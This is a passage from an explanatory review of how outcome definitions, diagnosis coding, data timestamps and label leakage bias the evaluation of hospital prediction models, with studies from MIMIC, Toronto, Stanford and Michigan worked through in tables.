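Cohen and colleagues used intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They excluded several groups, including patients who had received antibiotics before entering intensive care, because the database didn't show exactly when those patients' sepsis began. For each reading, they trained three kinds of model to estimate, every hour, the risk of sepsis in the next six hours: a gradient-boosted tree model, an LSTM (a neural network that processes measurements in sequence), and a modified Cox model (a form of regression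 for the time until an event).

| Onset of sepsis | Exclusions | Boosted trees | Neural network | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA rise | Own | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspicion of infection | Own | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Whichever came first | Own | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| SOFA rise | Equal | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| Suspicion of infection | Equal | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Whichever came first | Equal | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

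The boosted trees did best under every outcome definition, and the Cox model did worst. But the Cox model's AUROC for suspicion of infection (0.844) was higher than the trees' AUROC for whichever event came first (0.829). If two teams had published these figures in separate papers, a reader comparing the AUROCs would have chosen the weaker model.

Much of this comes from the choice of patients. Cohen and colleagues excluded everyone whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care. They excluded the most people when they dated onset from whichever came first, the rise in SOFA score or the suspicion of infection. For example, a patient whose SOFA score rose in the second hour and whose doctor suspected infection in the tenth was excluded under that definition, but included when suspicion marked the onset. By the tenth hour, the models had hours of data showing organ dysfunction.

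The team then retrained the models after removing the same early cases under all three readings. The gap between each model's highest and lowest results shrank from 0.040 to 0.022 for the trees, from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network and from 0.064 to 0.015 for the Cox model. The reversal also disappeared, because the Cox model's best result was now 0.795, well below the trees' worst.

The paper's main finding is that performance can depend more on the definition of onset than on the model. When the exclusions were the same for each definition, the model mattered more. The best and worst models differed by about 0.05 under each definition, while changing the definition changed any one model's performance by about 0.02 at most. Readers comparing published papers still face the larger effect of definition, because teams often base their exclusions on the onset time they choose.

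The smallest differences may be due to chance. The test sets contained 140 to 317 stays, and the published confidence intervals, about ±0.01, look too narrow for samples that small. The team may have resampled hourly predictions instead of patients.

Widening or narrowing the period in which the SOFA score had to rise changed the number of patients considerably but made little difference to the AUROC. Counting cultures from other parts of the body, as well as blood cultures, as evidence of suspected infection lowered every AUROC, by up to 0.037.

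When suspicion of infection is the outcome, the models predict when a doctor will take a culture or start antibiotics, so their high figures don't show that they were better at recognizing sepsis. Cohen and colleagues consider the SOFA rise the most clinically meaningful of the three outcomes, since sepsis is by definition organ dysfunction. Their argument is reasonable, but SOFA depends on blood tests that staff often do only once a day, so the recorded rise may come hours after the real one.

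### Codes and blood tests at two children's hospitals

Coding can differ between hospitals much more than patients do. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared 59,298 admissions at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with 24,639 at Stanford's children's hospital in California. The two hospitals' patients were similar in age, sex and length of stay. The researchers checked how often seven conditions that a blood test can reveal appeared in the test results and in the diagnosis codes. The table shows five of the conditions.

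| Condition | Abnormal test, Toronto | Abnormal test, Stanford | Coded, Toronto | Coded, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury (high creatinine) | 7.7% | 9.2% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| High potassium | 9.2% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low platelets | 18.0% | 15.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Low neutrophils (white blood cells) | 7.2% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Anemia | 25.0% | 42.6% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Abnormal creatinine was about 1.2 times as common at Stanford as in Toronto, but diagnosis codes for kidney injury were about 15 times as common. For potassium and platelets, the hospital where abnormal results were more common had the lower rate of codes. Compared with laboratory results, the codes had an average sensitivity of 20% and an average specificity of 98% across all seven conditions, several levels of severity and a further group of Stanford adults.

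The Toronto codes captured much less than the averages indicate. Staff there coded kidney injury in 176 admissions, while 4,553 admissions had an abnormal creatinine. Even if every code was correct, the codes covered at most 4% of those 4,553 admissions. The equivalent maximum at Stanford was 50%.

A high creatinine doesn't always mean acute kidney injury, since some children have long-standing kidney disease and some results are barely above normal. But this can't explain the shortage of codes in Toronto, where 616 admissions had a creatinine in the severe range, more than three times the number with a code.

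The Toronto codes were also a poor guide to which hospital units had more abnormal results. At Stanford, units with more abnormal results tended to have more codes, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.87 depending on the condition. In Toronto, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.36. A model trained on the Toronto codes could predict higher risk for patients in units that code more thoroughly, even when their actual risk is no higher.

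Guo and colleagues suggest that differences between Canadian and US coding may have contributed. Coding also varies widely within the US. Rhee and colleagues compared billing codes with clinical data from 4.3 million stays at 193 US hospitals. The sensitivity of the codes for sepsis ranged from 5% to 54% between hospitals, with a median of 30%. For kidney injury, it ranged from 26% to 84%. Of the hospitals in the best quarter for sepsis deaths by billing codes, 46% fell into a worse quarter by clinical data.

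### What missing codes do to the measures

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, have identical patients and identical alerts. At each, 100 of 1,000 stays involve sepsis, and the same model flags 150 stays, 70 of which are true cases. Coders record 80% of the sepsis cases at North and 20% at South. They miss cases at random and never record sepsis in a patient who didn't have it.

| Measure | True cases | North's codes | South's codes |
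|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Cases among the 150 flagged | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| PPV | 47% | 37% | 9% |

The model appears to raise far more false alarms at South, although it flagged the same patients at both hospitals. Sensitivity doesn't change, because coding that misses cases at random removes the same share of flagged and unflagged cases. Calibration becomes much worse. If the model correctly predicts 100 cases at each hospital, it seems to overestimate the risk by a quarter at North and by a factor of five at South.

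The AUROC hardly changes. The uncoded cases join the patients without the outcome, and a coded case ranks above an uncoded one only half the time. If c is the share of uncoded cases among all the stays without a code, then

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c × ½

At North, c is 20/920, and at South it is 80/980. A true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.84 at North and 0.82 at South. So two hospitals can report nearly the same AUROC while their PPVs differ by a factor of four.

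Coding is unlikely to be random. Al-Sultani and colleagues describe how mild sepsis can go uncoded when another diagnosis is more important or takes more resources to treat. Coders can also miss a case when a doctor writes down only the infection. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* (Mellhammar, Wollter and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence, from southern Sweden, that severe cases are coded more often. Trained reviewers read the records of 997 patients, and the researchers used these reviews to estimate sepsis rates for the whole region.

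Record review found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients, but only 1.0% of hospital patients had an explicit sepsis code, and the codes had a sensitivity of 25%. Of the patients with sepsis by record review, 15.5% died within 30 days. The 30-day mortality was 18.9% among patients with any explicit code, a difference within the margin of error, and 29.1% among those with the codes reserved for severe sepsis and septic shock, a difference larger than the margin of error.

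For the invented hospitals, suppose 50 of the 100 cases are severe and 50 are mild, and the model flags 45 of the severe cases and 25 of the mild ones. Coders at North record all the severe cases and 30 of the mild ones, and the model flagged 15 of those 30. Coders at South record only 20 severe cases, and the model flagged 18 of them.

| Measure | True cases | North's codes | South's codes |
|---|---|---|---|
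| Cases | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Cases among the 150 flagged | 70 | 60 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| PPV | 47% | 40% | 12% |

The hospital with the worse coding now reports the better sensitivity, and its AUROC can rise too. Suppose the model ranks a severe case above a patient without sepsis 93% of the time, a mild case above a patient without sepsis 77% of the time, and a severe case above a mild one 70% of the time. The true AUROC is 0.85, but the measured AUROC is 0.86 at North and 0.91 at South.

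If coding were random, a researcher who knew the coding rate could recover the true PPV by dividing the observed PPV by that rate. For South, 9.3% divided by 0.2 gives the correct 47%. When severe cases are more likely to be coded, the observed PPV is 12% and the same correction gives 60% instead of 47%, so knowing the overall coding rate isn't enough to recover the true PPV.

False codes affect measured sensitivity differently. In the example of random coding at South, coders might also give a sepsis code to 18 of the 900 patients without sepsis. This rate of 2% is close to the average false-code rate that Guo and colleagues found. If the model flags two of these 18, it has found 16 of 38 coded cases, and its measured sensitivity drops from 70% to 42%. When true cases seldom get a code, false codes can make up almost half of the coded cases even if the coding has a specificity of 98%.

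### Kidney injury, death and readmission

Doctors usually define acute kidney injury as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline within a week. Choosing the baseline is difficult. Suppose a woman's creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL three months ago, 1.4 on arrival at the hospital and 1.6 the next day. She has kidney injury if the baseline is the old value, a rise of 60%, but not if it is the value on arrival, a rise of only 0.2 mg/dL.

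The choice of baseline also changes how hard the prediction is. With a baseline from before admission, many patients already have kidney injury when they arrive, and a model can identify them from their first blood test. With the arrival baseline, the model has to predict which patients will get worse in hospital. When no earlier value exists, some researchers assume that the patient's kidneys were previously normal, and so can count long-standing kidney disease as a new injury.

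A fixed cut-off needs no baseline, but hospitals may set it differently. Guo and colleagues first counted results outside each hospital's own normal range, then results beyond a shared limit. High potassium was more common in Toronto than at Stanford by the hospitals' own ranges (9.2% against 6.5%), but less common by the shared limit for mild cases (5.7% against 7.5%).

Death is easier to recognize, but researchers still have to choose the place and time period in which to count it. For example, two hospitals might each treat 1,000 patients, 60 of whom die within 30 days. At both, a model flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 60, so its PPV for death within 30 days is 40%. At the first hospital, 48 of the 60 die before discharge. The second sends more dying patients to hospices, so only 30 die before discharge. If the model flags two thirds of the patients who die before discharge at each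 hospital, its PPV for death in hospital is 32% at the first and 20% at the second.

Death within 30 days is therefore the fairer outcome for comparing hospitals, but researchers need a death register or another outside source to count it. With only the hospital's records, they would count someone who dies at home on day ten as a survivor. Alternatively, Albu and colleagues suggest counting contact with palliative care or transfer to it, as well as death. This outcome is less affected by where patients die, but it also depends on when doctors refer them to palliative care.

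Readmissions can be missed, just as outcomes can go uncoded. When researchers count only returns to the same hospital, as they did in Lucerne, a patient readmitted elsewhere is counted as not readmitted. If a fifth of returning patients go elsewhere at random, the effect is the same as that of North's random coding, and the PPV falls by a fifth. More readmissions will be missed in a city with ten hospitals than in a valley with one. Patients who go elsewhere may also differ from those who come back, for instance because they live farther away, and then sensitivity and the AUROC can change too.

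### Training a model on one label and testing it on another

A poor label can also affect the model itself. In *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (2022), van Os, Kanning and colleagues measured this with Dutch general practice records for 89,491 people aged 40 to 65. Their models predicted a first heart attack, stroke or mini-stroke from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The reference label counted an event if a person's record contained either a diagnosis code or the start of a clot-preventing drug, which doctors commonly prescribe after such an event.

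The team trained one model on the reference label and another on diagnosis codes alone, then tested both against the reference label in different patients. The AUROC, in a version that allows for the timing of events, was 0.67 for the first model and 0.66 for the second. But the second model greatly underestimated the risk, because the event rate was 3.4% in its training data and 7.5% in the test data. The paper's text and results table give opposite signs for the calibration error, but the difference in event rates makes underestimation almost certain.

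The ranking held because the same people, mostly older people and smokers, were at higher risk under both labels. But a doctor who treated everyone above a set risk would have treated far fewer people using the second model.

It is less clear which model was closer to the truth. Of the 6,736 events under the reference label, 2,071 were counted only because of an aspirin prescription. Dutch doctors also prescribed aspirin for pain and for stable angina (chest pain on exertion), so some of these people had probably not had an event. Van Os and colleagues had no independent record of who had actually had an event. The study therefore shows that changing the label can halve the predicted risk, but not that the model trained on diagnosis codes was wrong by that amount.

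Recent research still mixes labels in this way. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid et al., 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models for infections and other complications after abdominal surgery. Six had sepsis as their main outcome, and three of these used Sepsis-3. Another used criteria based on signs of inflammation and reported an AUROC of 0.71. One used a bedside score of blood pressure, breathing rate and alertness as a stand-in for sepsis and reported 0.961.

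In the remaining study, Shu and colleagues defined sepsis by ICD-10 codes when developing their model and by Sepsis-3 when validating it externally on patients from MIMIC-IV. The AUROC fell from 0.892 in internal testing to 0.782 in external validation. Some of that drop may reflect the new hospital and some the new label, but the published figures can't separate the two effects. Alghoul and colleagues declined to rank or pool the sepsis models, partly because of such differences.

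### Codes or clinical criteria?

Codes cost little to obtain, and most hospitals already produce them in a standard format. Researchers can use them to study millions of stays, including those at hospitals that wouldn't share blood test results. Codes may be good enough for some outcomes, particularly when the exact time doesn't matter and doctors usually record the condition.

Sepsis and kidney injury don't meet those conditions. Albu and colleagues consider codes generally unsuitable for predicting acute events during a stay, because they don't record the time of onset. They also note that emergency departments may code only the complaint that brought the patient in. The standard format makes codes look more comparable than they are, since not all coding offices use a code such as "A41" in the same way. This inconsistency also causes problems when codes are used as model inputs.

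Clinical criteria reflect the illness more directly than codes do, and they give a time of onset. They also match case-by-case reviews much better. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* reports a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98% for the CDC definition, and 89% and 99% for a Swedish program that applies Sepsis-3 automatically. These figures come from different patients, so they don't show which definition is better, but both sensitivities are far above the 25% to 30% typical of sepsis codes.

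The main objection to clinical criteria is that they depend on what staff measure and do. A high lactate goes unrecorded if nobody tests for it, and researchers often treat missing SOFA values as normal. Staff in Toronto ordered fewer blood tests per day than staff at Stanford, which may explain some of the difference in abnormal results. Two of the CDC's signs of organ dysfunction are treatments (a ventilator and drugs to raise blood pressure), so the definition is more likely to count patients who receive aggressive care. It may miss a frail patient with equally severe sepsis who declines intensive care.

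The evidence suggests that this weakness is smaller than the weakness of codes. In the two children's hospitals, the rates of abnormal results differed less than twofold for most conditions, while the rates of codes differed 2- to 27-fold. Clinical criteria are the better choice for comparing sepsis or kidney injury models across hospitals, provided that researchers also report how often each hospital does the necessary tests.

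They still have to agree on which criteria. EB Medicine, a publisher for emergency doctors, notes that patients may meet the SEP-1 criteria for sepsis but not the current consensus definition. When CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, asked for comments on a planned measure of deaths from sepsis, three respondents objected to its use of inflammation criteria and ICD-10 codes and wanted the CDC definition alone. Programmers can also interpret the same written definition differently, as the nine teams did with one cohort description. Albu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the code on unusual cases and comparing its results with any older labels the hospital has.

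Having experts read the records is the most direct check, but it takes a lot of work. Al-Sultani and colleagues describe one project in which an 18-member committee labelled 375 emergency visits. In the Swedish study, Mellhammar and colleagues reduced the work by deliberately choosing more records from patients with codes for sepsis or infection, then weighting the results to represent everyone. With a sample like this from each hospital, researchers could estimate how many cases the local label misses and whether they are mostly mild.

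## Would the data have been available at the time of prediction?

When researchers label a stay, they can use everything the hospital eventually learned about the patient, even a culture result that came back two days later. A model's inputs must be limited to what the record held at the prediction time, because software on the ward has nothing else to use. Stored records often don't show when an entry arrived. Many instead show when something happened to the patient or when the entry was last edited. Researchers who treat either time as the time of arrival can, without noticing, give a model information that wasn't yet available.

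### One blood test through the record

Suppose the man with pneumonia has a creatinine test soon after he arrives. The times below are invented, but the steps are those a test result usually goes through.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Doctor orders the test | 8:40 p.m. |
| Nurse collects the blood | 9:00 p.m. |
| Preliminary result, 2.1 mg/dL, reaches the record | 10:00 p.m. |
| Laboratory validates the result | 10:30 p.m. |
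| Laboratory corrects the value to 1.2 mg/dL | 7:15 a.m. |
| Result reaches the research database | Three days later |

A live model has no creatinine value at 9:30 and a value of 2.1 at 11:00. If a researcher treats the result as available when the blood was collected, the model in the study has a value at 9:30, half an hour before the result existed. That value will probably be the corrected 1.2 rather than 2.1, because most record systems don't keep a full history of changes. If the research database also holds only the time of the last change, the result seems to arrive at 7:15 in the morning, so the model in the study has no creatinine value all night. Albu and colleagues note that laboratories rarely change a value, but they routinely update and validate results over minutes or hours.

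Albu and colleagues recommend dating a model's inputs by when the result became available in the system. They recommend dating outcomes by collection time, because the result describes the patient's state when the nurse took the blood. Suppose a blood sample taken at 9:00 shows kidney injury, the result arrives at 10:00, and a model raises an alert at 9:30. The alert comes half an hour after onset if onset is dated by collection time, but half an hour before if it is dated by result time. Collection time is stricter and medically more accurate, although staff would still have had the alert before the laboratory result.

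Using collection times makes a routine blood test result appear available about an hour too early. For a blood culture, the error is often more than a day, because bacteria need time to grow. How much this matters depends on when the model runs. If nurses on a ward collect blood at six in the morning and results arrive at seven, a model that runs daily at 6:30 has only the previous day's results, but a study that uses collection times would include that morning's. If the model ran at eight, using collection times would make no difference for these tests.

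Some entries, commonly pharmacy orders, have a date but no time, and many programs read a bare date as midnight. A prediction made at 2 a.m. could then use an antibiotic order that a doctor placed at 10 a.m., eight hours later. This is a serious error in a sepsis model because the order is a sign that the doctor suspected infection. Albu and colleagues suggest placing such entries at the end of the day. A less cautious option is to use a typical time, such as noon, if staff place nearly all orders before then.

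### Backdated vital signs

Nurses often enter observations after the fact and give the time when they saw the patient. In one example from Albu and colleagues, a nurse enters a wound care observation at 10:13 and dates it 8:20. In another, a nurse finishes a task at the bedside at 9:12 and enters it at 11:31, and the software fills in the planned time, 8:00. A large share of entries on the exact hour is a sign of late entry, but it can also mean that staff planned a task and never did it.

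These times suit patient care, since a doctor wants to know when the patient had a fever, but they mislead anyone testing a warning system. Say a nurse finds at 1:10 that the man with pneumonia is short of oxygen. She calls for help and stays with him until he moves to intensive care at 2:00. At 2:30 she enters the reading and dates it 1:10. In a retrospective study, the model would appear to warn staff 50 minutes before the transfer, when on the ward the warning would have come half an hour after he left.

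Delays like this are probably longest for the patients who matter most to the evaluation, because staff treat an emergency before recording their readings. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate on a ward, and 60 of them have an abnormal reading dated before the transfer that triggers an alert. If nurses entered 20 of those readings after the transfer, sensitivity would be 60% in the study but 40% in real use.

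Drug records have the same two times. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* distinguishes when a nurse gave a drug from when the nurse filed the entry. The gap is often trivial but can be long on a busy ward. The researchers were building software to catch medication errors as they happened. Waiting longer for late entries delayed detection, but a short wait produced false alarms about doses that nurses had given but not yet recorded.

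Staff may also deliberately adjust the times they record. In interviews for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, one nurse described giving insulin before the doctor had updated the order, then recording the times so that they looked correct. Another described checking off a whole morning's patient education at noon. Researchers can't recover the real sequence of events from such entries.

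Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, recommend using only the time at which the record system stored each entry. The nurse's 1:10 reading would then enter the study at 2:30, when it was saved to the record. Hospitals don't always extract this time for research, and some systems don't keep it. Where it is missing, Albu and colleagues suggest moving doubtful entries to the end of the nurse's shift.

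They also describe a useful test of the software that prepares the data. The researcher processes a whole stay at once, then processes it again in steps, giving the software only the data up to each prediction time. The inputs for each prediction should be the same in both runs. A mismatch reveals a programming error, such as linking a prediction to a blood test taken the next day. But the test can't detect a backdated reading if the data contain only the backdated time, because both runs will use that time.

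### One diagnosis through the record

Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who comes to hospital with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis. The patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest several days later and dies. On the first day, the record contains only abdominal pain. The final diagnosis codes cover everything that happened, and the research database attaches them to the stay without times. A model that is supposed to predict death from first-day data can therefore use the code for a cardiac arrest that happened days later.

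US hospitals also mark diagnosis codes with a present-on-admission flag, but the flag doesn't show when doctors made the diagnosis. Coders assign it after they assign the code, and it records whether the patient had the condition on arrival, even if nobody knew at the time. Appendicitis that doctors had yet to find on arrival would get the flag, while a cardiac arrest later in the stay would not. Filtering by the flag would therefore remove some of the worst leaks of later information but leave subtler ones.

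Some codes describe conditions that staff knew about from the start of the stay, such as a broken leg or long-standing diabetes. Codes from earlier stays are more likely to have been available at the time of prediction, but even these need checking, because hospitals sometimes revise codes during disputes with insurers, months after the patient has gone home.

### Predicting death from discharge codes

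Ramadan and colleagues tested how well models could predict death in hospital using only the ICD codes from the same stay. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They trained three kinds of model on the earliest 70% of admissions and tested them on the latest 20%, leaving out patients who also appeared in the training data.

| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
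|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.976 | 0.973–0.980 |
| XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.968–0.977 |
| Random forest | 0.971 | 0.967–0.974 |

According to Ramadan and colleagues, these results are better than those of published models that used the same database and many more kinds of data. The models did better because they relied on codes that are entered too late for a prediction to be useful. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113, and a code for a palliative care encounter by 98. The two tree-based models relied most on codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status.

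A single code of this kind can produce an AUROC at least as high as that of many real models that use dozens of vital signs and blood tests. In a hypothetical hospital, 20 of 1,000 patients die. Coders later record palliative care for 12 of those 20 and for 10 of the 980 survivors. For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is (0.60 + 0.99)/2, or 0.79.

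Some of the influential codes have no obvious link with dying. Acute sinusitis multiplied the odds of death by 37, probably because the code was rare and happened to appear in a few patients who died. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. This is a guess, because their measure of importance doesn't show whether a code raised or lowered the predicted risk. The corneal injury code might have raised it, since sedated patients can also injure their eyes.

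The AUROC of 0.976 shows how high a model can score with hindsight, but not how much hindsight added. Some of the codes were for chronic diseases that doctors already knew about, which would have helped prediction on the first day. Ramadan and colleagues could have separated the effect of hindsight from that of known diseases by training another model only on codes from earlier stays. The wide range of patients, from people briefly in the emergency department to people in intensive care, also makes a high AUROC easier to reach.

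### How common the mistake is

To find out how often researchers use such codes, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for prediction studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. They went through the results in order of citations per year until they had 50 studies for each version, which took 140 articles. Of the 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happened during the same stay, and 37 of those 92 (40%) used ICD codes from that stay as inputs. According to the documentation for both versions of MIMIC, these codes are assigned after discharge.

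The sample consists of the most cited studies of one hospital's data, so 40% is not an estimate for all MIMIC studies or for prediction studies in general. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can't check the code, but they acknowledge that they have no evidence for this. They also recorded only whether a study used the codes, not how much the codes improved its results. The improvement may have ranged from very little for a study that included only a diabetes code to a great deal for one that included every code.

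They recommend that researchers fix the prediction time before choosing inputs, then ask doctors and the people who run the database whether each input is really known by that time. Researchers can also use the times when data were stored to build a timeline of a patient's stay and check what was available at the prediction time. Each paper should include a short "variable availability statement" giving the source and assumed timing of every kind of input. For diagnoses, the list of current problems that doctors keep during the stay could replace billing codes if its entries have times. MIMIC has no such list, so researchers using it have to leave out same-stay diagnoses or find them in other data.

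An input can leak the outcome even when its storage time is correct. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticized a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure in the following year with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure. The prescriptions may well have been in the record at the time of prediction, but they suggest that many of the "new" patients already had the condition and lacked only the diagnosis.

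In their own example, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. Patients usually go on a ventilator after they reach intensive care, and removing mechanical ventilation from the inputs cut the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the PPV from 49% to 17%. They argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that researchers have to think through how each input comes about. This seems right, although ranking inputs by importance is an easy way to find ones that might leak the outcome, and would have exposed both the blood pressure drugs and the palliative care codes.

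### Separating the passage of time from the change of data

Researchers usually develop a model on a research database, which holds cleaned copies of old records, but in live use the model gets its data directly from the hospital's record system. The live test also comes later than the retrospective one, so a drop in performance could result from new patients and treatments or from the new data source.

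*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) separated these two causes at the University of Michigan. The model it tested estimated each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. It was a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on 175,934 stays from 2013 to 2017. From July 2020 to June 2021, it scored every eligible adult patient each day, and only the research team could see the scores.

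The research database was too slow for this purpose. Software copied the record system every night into one database and then into another, and an entry took between a day and a week to arrive. The team therefore built a second route that delivered data on current drugs, vital signs and locations within eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift. Information about earlier stays still came partly from the research database.

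After the live year had ended, Ötles and colleagues extracted the same year's data again from the research database. This gave them three results for one unchanged model:

| Data | Stays | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live data, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ in the year but not in the source of the data. The last two differ in the source but cover the same patients. If A is the AUROC on each dataset, then

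A(research, 2019–20) − A(live, 2020–21) = [A(research, 2019–20) − A(research, 2020–21)] + [A(research, 2020–21) − A(live, 2020–21)]

The 2020–21 research figure appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels out. With the numbers from the table,

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The AUROC fell by 0.011 in total. The passage of time raised it by 0.005, and the change of data source lowered it by 0.016. Comparing only the first and last rows would have understated the effect of the data source, because the later year was slightly easier to predict. Ötles and colleagues think precautions against COVID-19 may have reduced infections caught in hospital and left a larger share of cases that are easier to identify.

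All of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes zero, and Ötles and colleagues report that the loss from the change of source was not statistically significant either. There were only 157 infections in the first year and 188 in the second. Two of the datasets covered the same stays, but the team resampled each dataset separately. Resampling the same patients from both would probably have given a narrower interval for the 0.016 loss.

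The predicted risks became less accurate mainly because of the passage of time, not the change in data source. The Brier score worsened by 0.023 between the two years and by only 0.003 when the source changed, and the confidence interval for the total excludes zero. So the paper's main conclusion, that the data source mattered more than the passage of time, holds only for ranking patients, and the evidence for that is weak.

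Neither year's Brier score is good, although the paper calls the model's calibration fair. Only 0.6% of patients in the first year had the infection, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.6% would have had a Brier score of about 0.006. The model's score that year was 0.163, about the same as if it had given every uninfected patient a risk of 40%. The score was this high partly because the team used each patient's highest risk score from the whole stay. The worse result in the second year suggests that the risk scores rose further, which may also help explain why the PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6% with the alert threshold unchanged.

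### Which inputs differed

Ötles and colleagues compared the live inputs with the research version for every patient on every day. Of the 8,070 inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed at least once, and 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The resulting scores were still similar, with a correlation of 0.9.

Large differences between the live and research scores came mostly from failures of the live system. It failed to run on 10 of 356 days because of a fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers. In 46 stays, the highest live score differed from the highest research score by at least 0.5, and 41 of those stays included many days without a live score. A retrospective study can't capture this problem, because a research database lets the model run for every past day.

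An input can differ often between the live and research data without affecting the predictions. The team therefore also took the live data for the first half of the study, replaced one group of inputs at a time with the research version, and recalculated the AUROC.

| Inputs replaced with the research version | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | |
| Drugs before this stay | 0.787 | +0.018 |
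| Drugs during this stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

The largest change came from data on drugs that patients had received before they arrived, although one would expect those data to be final. The research database was up to a week behind, so the live system had to combine two sources to cover the previous 90 days. It also used a code that staff can change later to determine which earlier visits counted as hospital stays.

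Replacing the vital signs made the model slightly worse, so there is no sign that backdating had inflated its retrospective result. This is weak evidence about sepsis models, because Epic's recalculate every 15 or 20 minutes, while this model runs once a day and predicts an infection that may be days away, so a delay of a few hours hardly matters to it. The swaps also have no confidence intervals, and the gain from a single group exceeds the whole year's loss of 0.016, so they are more useful for deciding where to look than as measurements.

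Some of the differences were faults in the live system, which Ötles and colleagues could fix. For example, the record system sent the same patient locations down both routes, but the two sets of software processed them differently. Other differences arose because the research database included later changes and additions to the records. Doctors cancel and change drug orders, laboratories rename results after further tests, and a marker that a result is abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. The team addressed the problem with drug orders by using the doses nurses had given, which arrive later than orders but rarely change.

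The hospital could reach 0.783 with better software if the live system was at fault, but no live system could reach it if the research data included information that wasn't yet available at the time of prediction. The swap test can't distinguish these explanations, because the research version of an input may be better for either reason. Ötles and colleagues would like hospitals to keep a record of what the database held at every moment, which would settle the question, but few record systems can do this.

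### Silent deployments

Researchers call a live test with hidden scores, like the one at Michigan, a silent deployment or silent trial. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. With an infection rate of 0.7%, for example, observing 100 infections takes more than 14,000 stays, or about six months at Michigan.

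In the most systematic comparison, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023, *DEPLOYR*) silently ran 12 models at Stanford that predicted whether a blood test would come back abnormal, each time a doctor ordered one. They had trained the models on orders from 2015 to 2021 and ran them live for five weeks in early 2023. All 12 had a lower AUROC in live use, with drops ranging from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium and averaging about 0.05.

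Corbin and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Patients or practices may have changed, some inputs in the research database may not have been available live, or the team may have matched the two data sources imperfectly. They did not extract the data for the live period again from the research database, so they can't say how much each contributed. Because the test results arrived soon after the predictions, the trial could be short, but its five winter weeks may not represent a whole year.

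*From prediction to practice* describes a hospital that silently ran a model to predict missed MRI appointments for 13 months. The model's AUROC was 0.61 on 5,882 live appointments, down from 0.65 in validation. The researchers attribute part of the drop to changes in the data over time. The model's most useful input was the stated reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments with no stated reason fell from about 14% in the early training years to 5% or 6% by the end of the project.

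At a London children's hospital, by contrast, a model that sorted heart patients into short and long stays did about as well in live use as on its test data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports an average accuracy of 78% over six months. In an earlier test in several German hospitals, models also did about as well on live data as on retrospective data, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Models Accurately Predict Clinical Risks in Multiple Hospitals Using Live Data*.

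The University of California, Los Angeles, had to change its model before using it. The original model predicted death after surgery from 58 inputs, with an AUROC of 0.925 (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*). The live data system could not handle all of these inputs. Two of them, the procedure code and the admission case number, did not exist until after the operation. The team also dropped the patient's location before surgery, because the record sometimes gave a general surgical location for people who had come from intensive care. The revised model used 32 inputs and had an AUROC of about 0.87.

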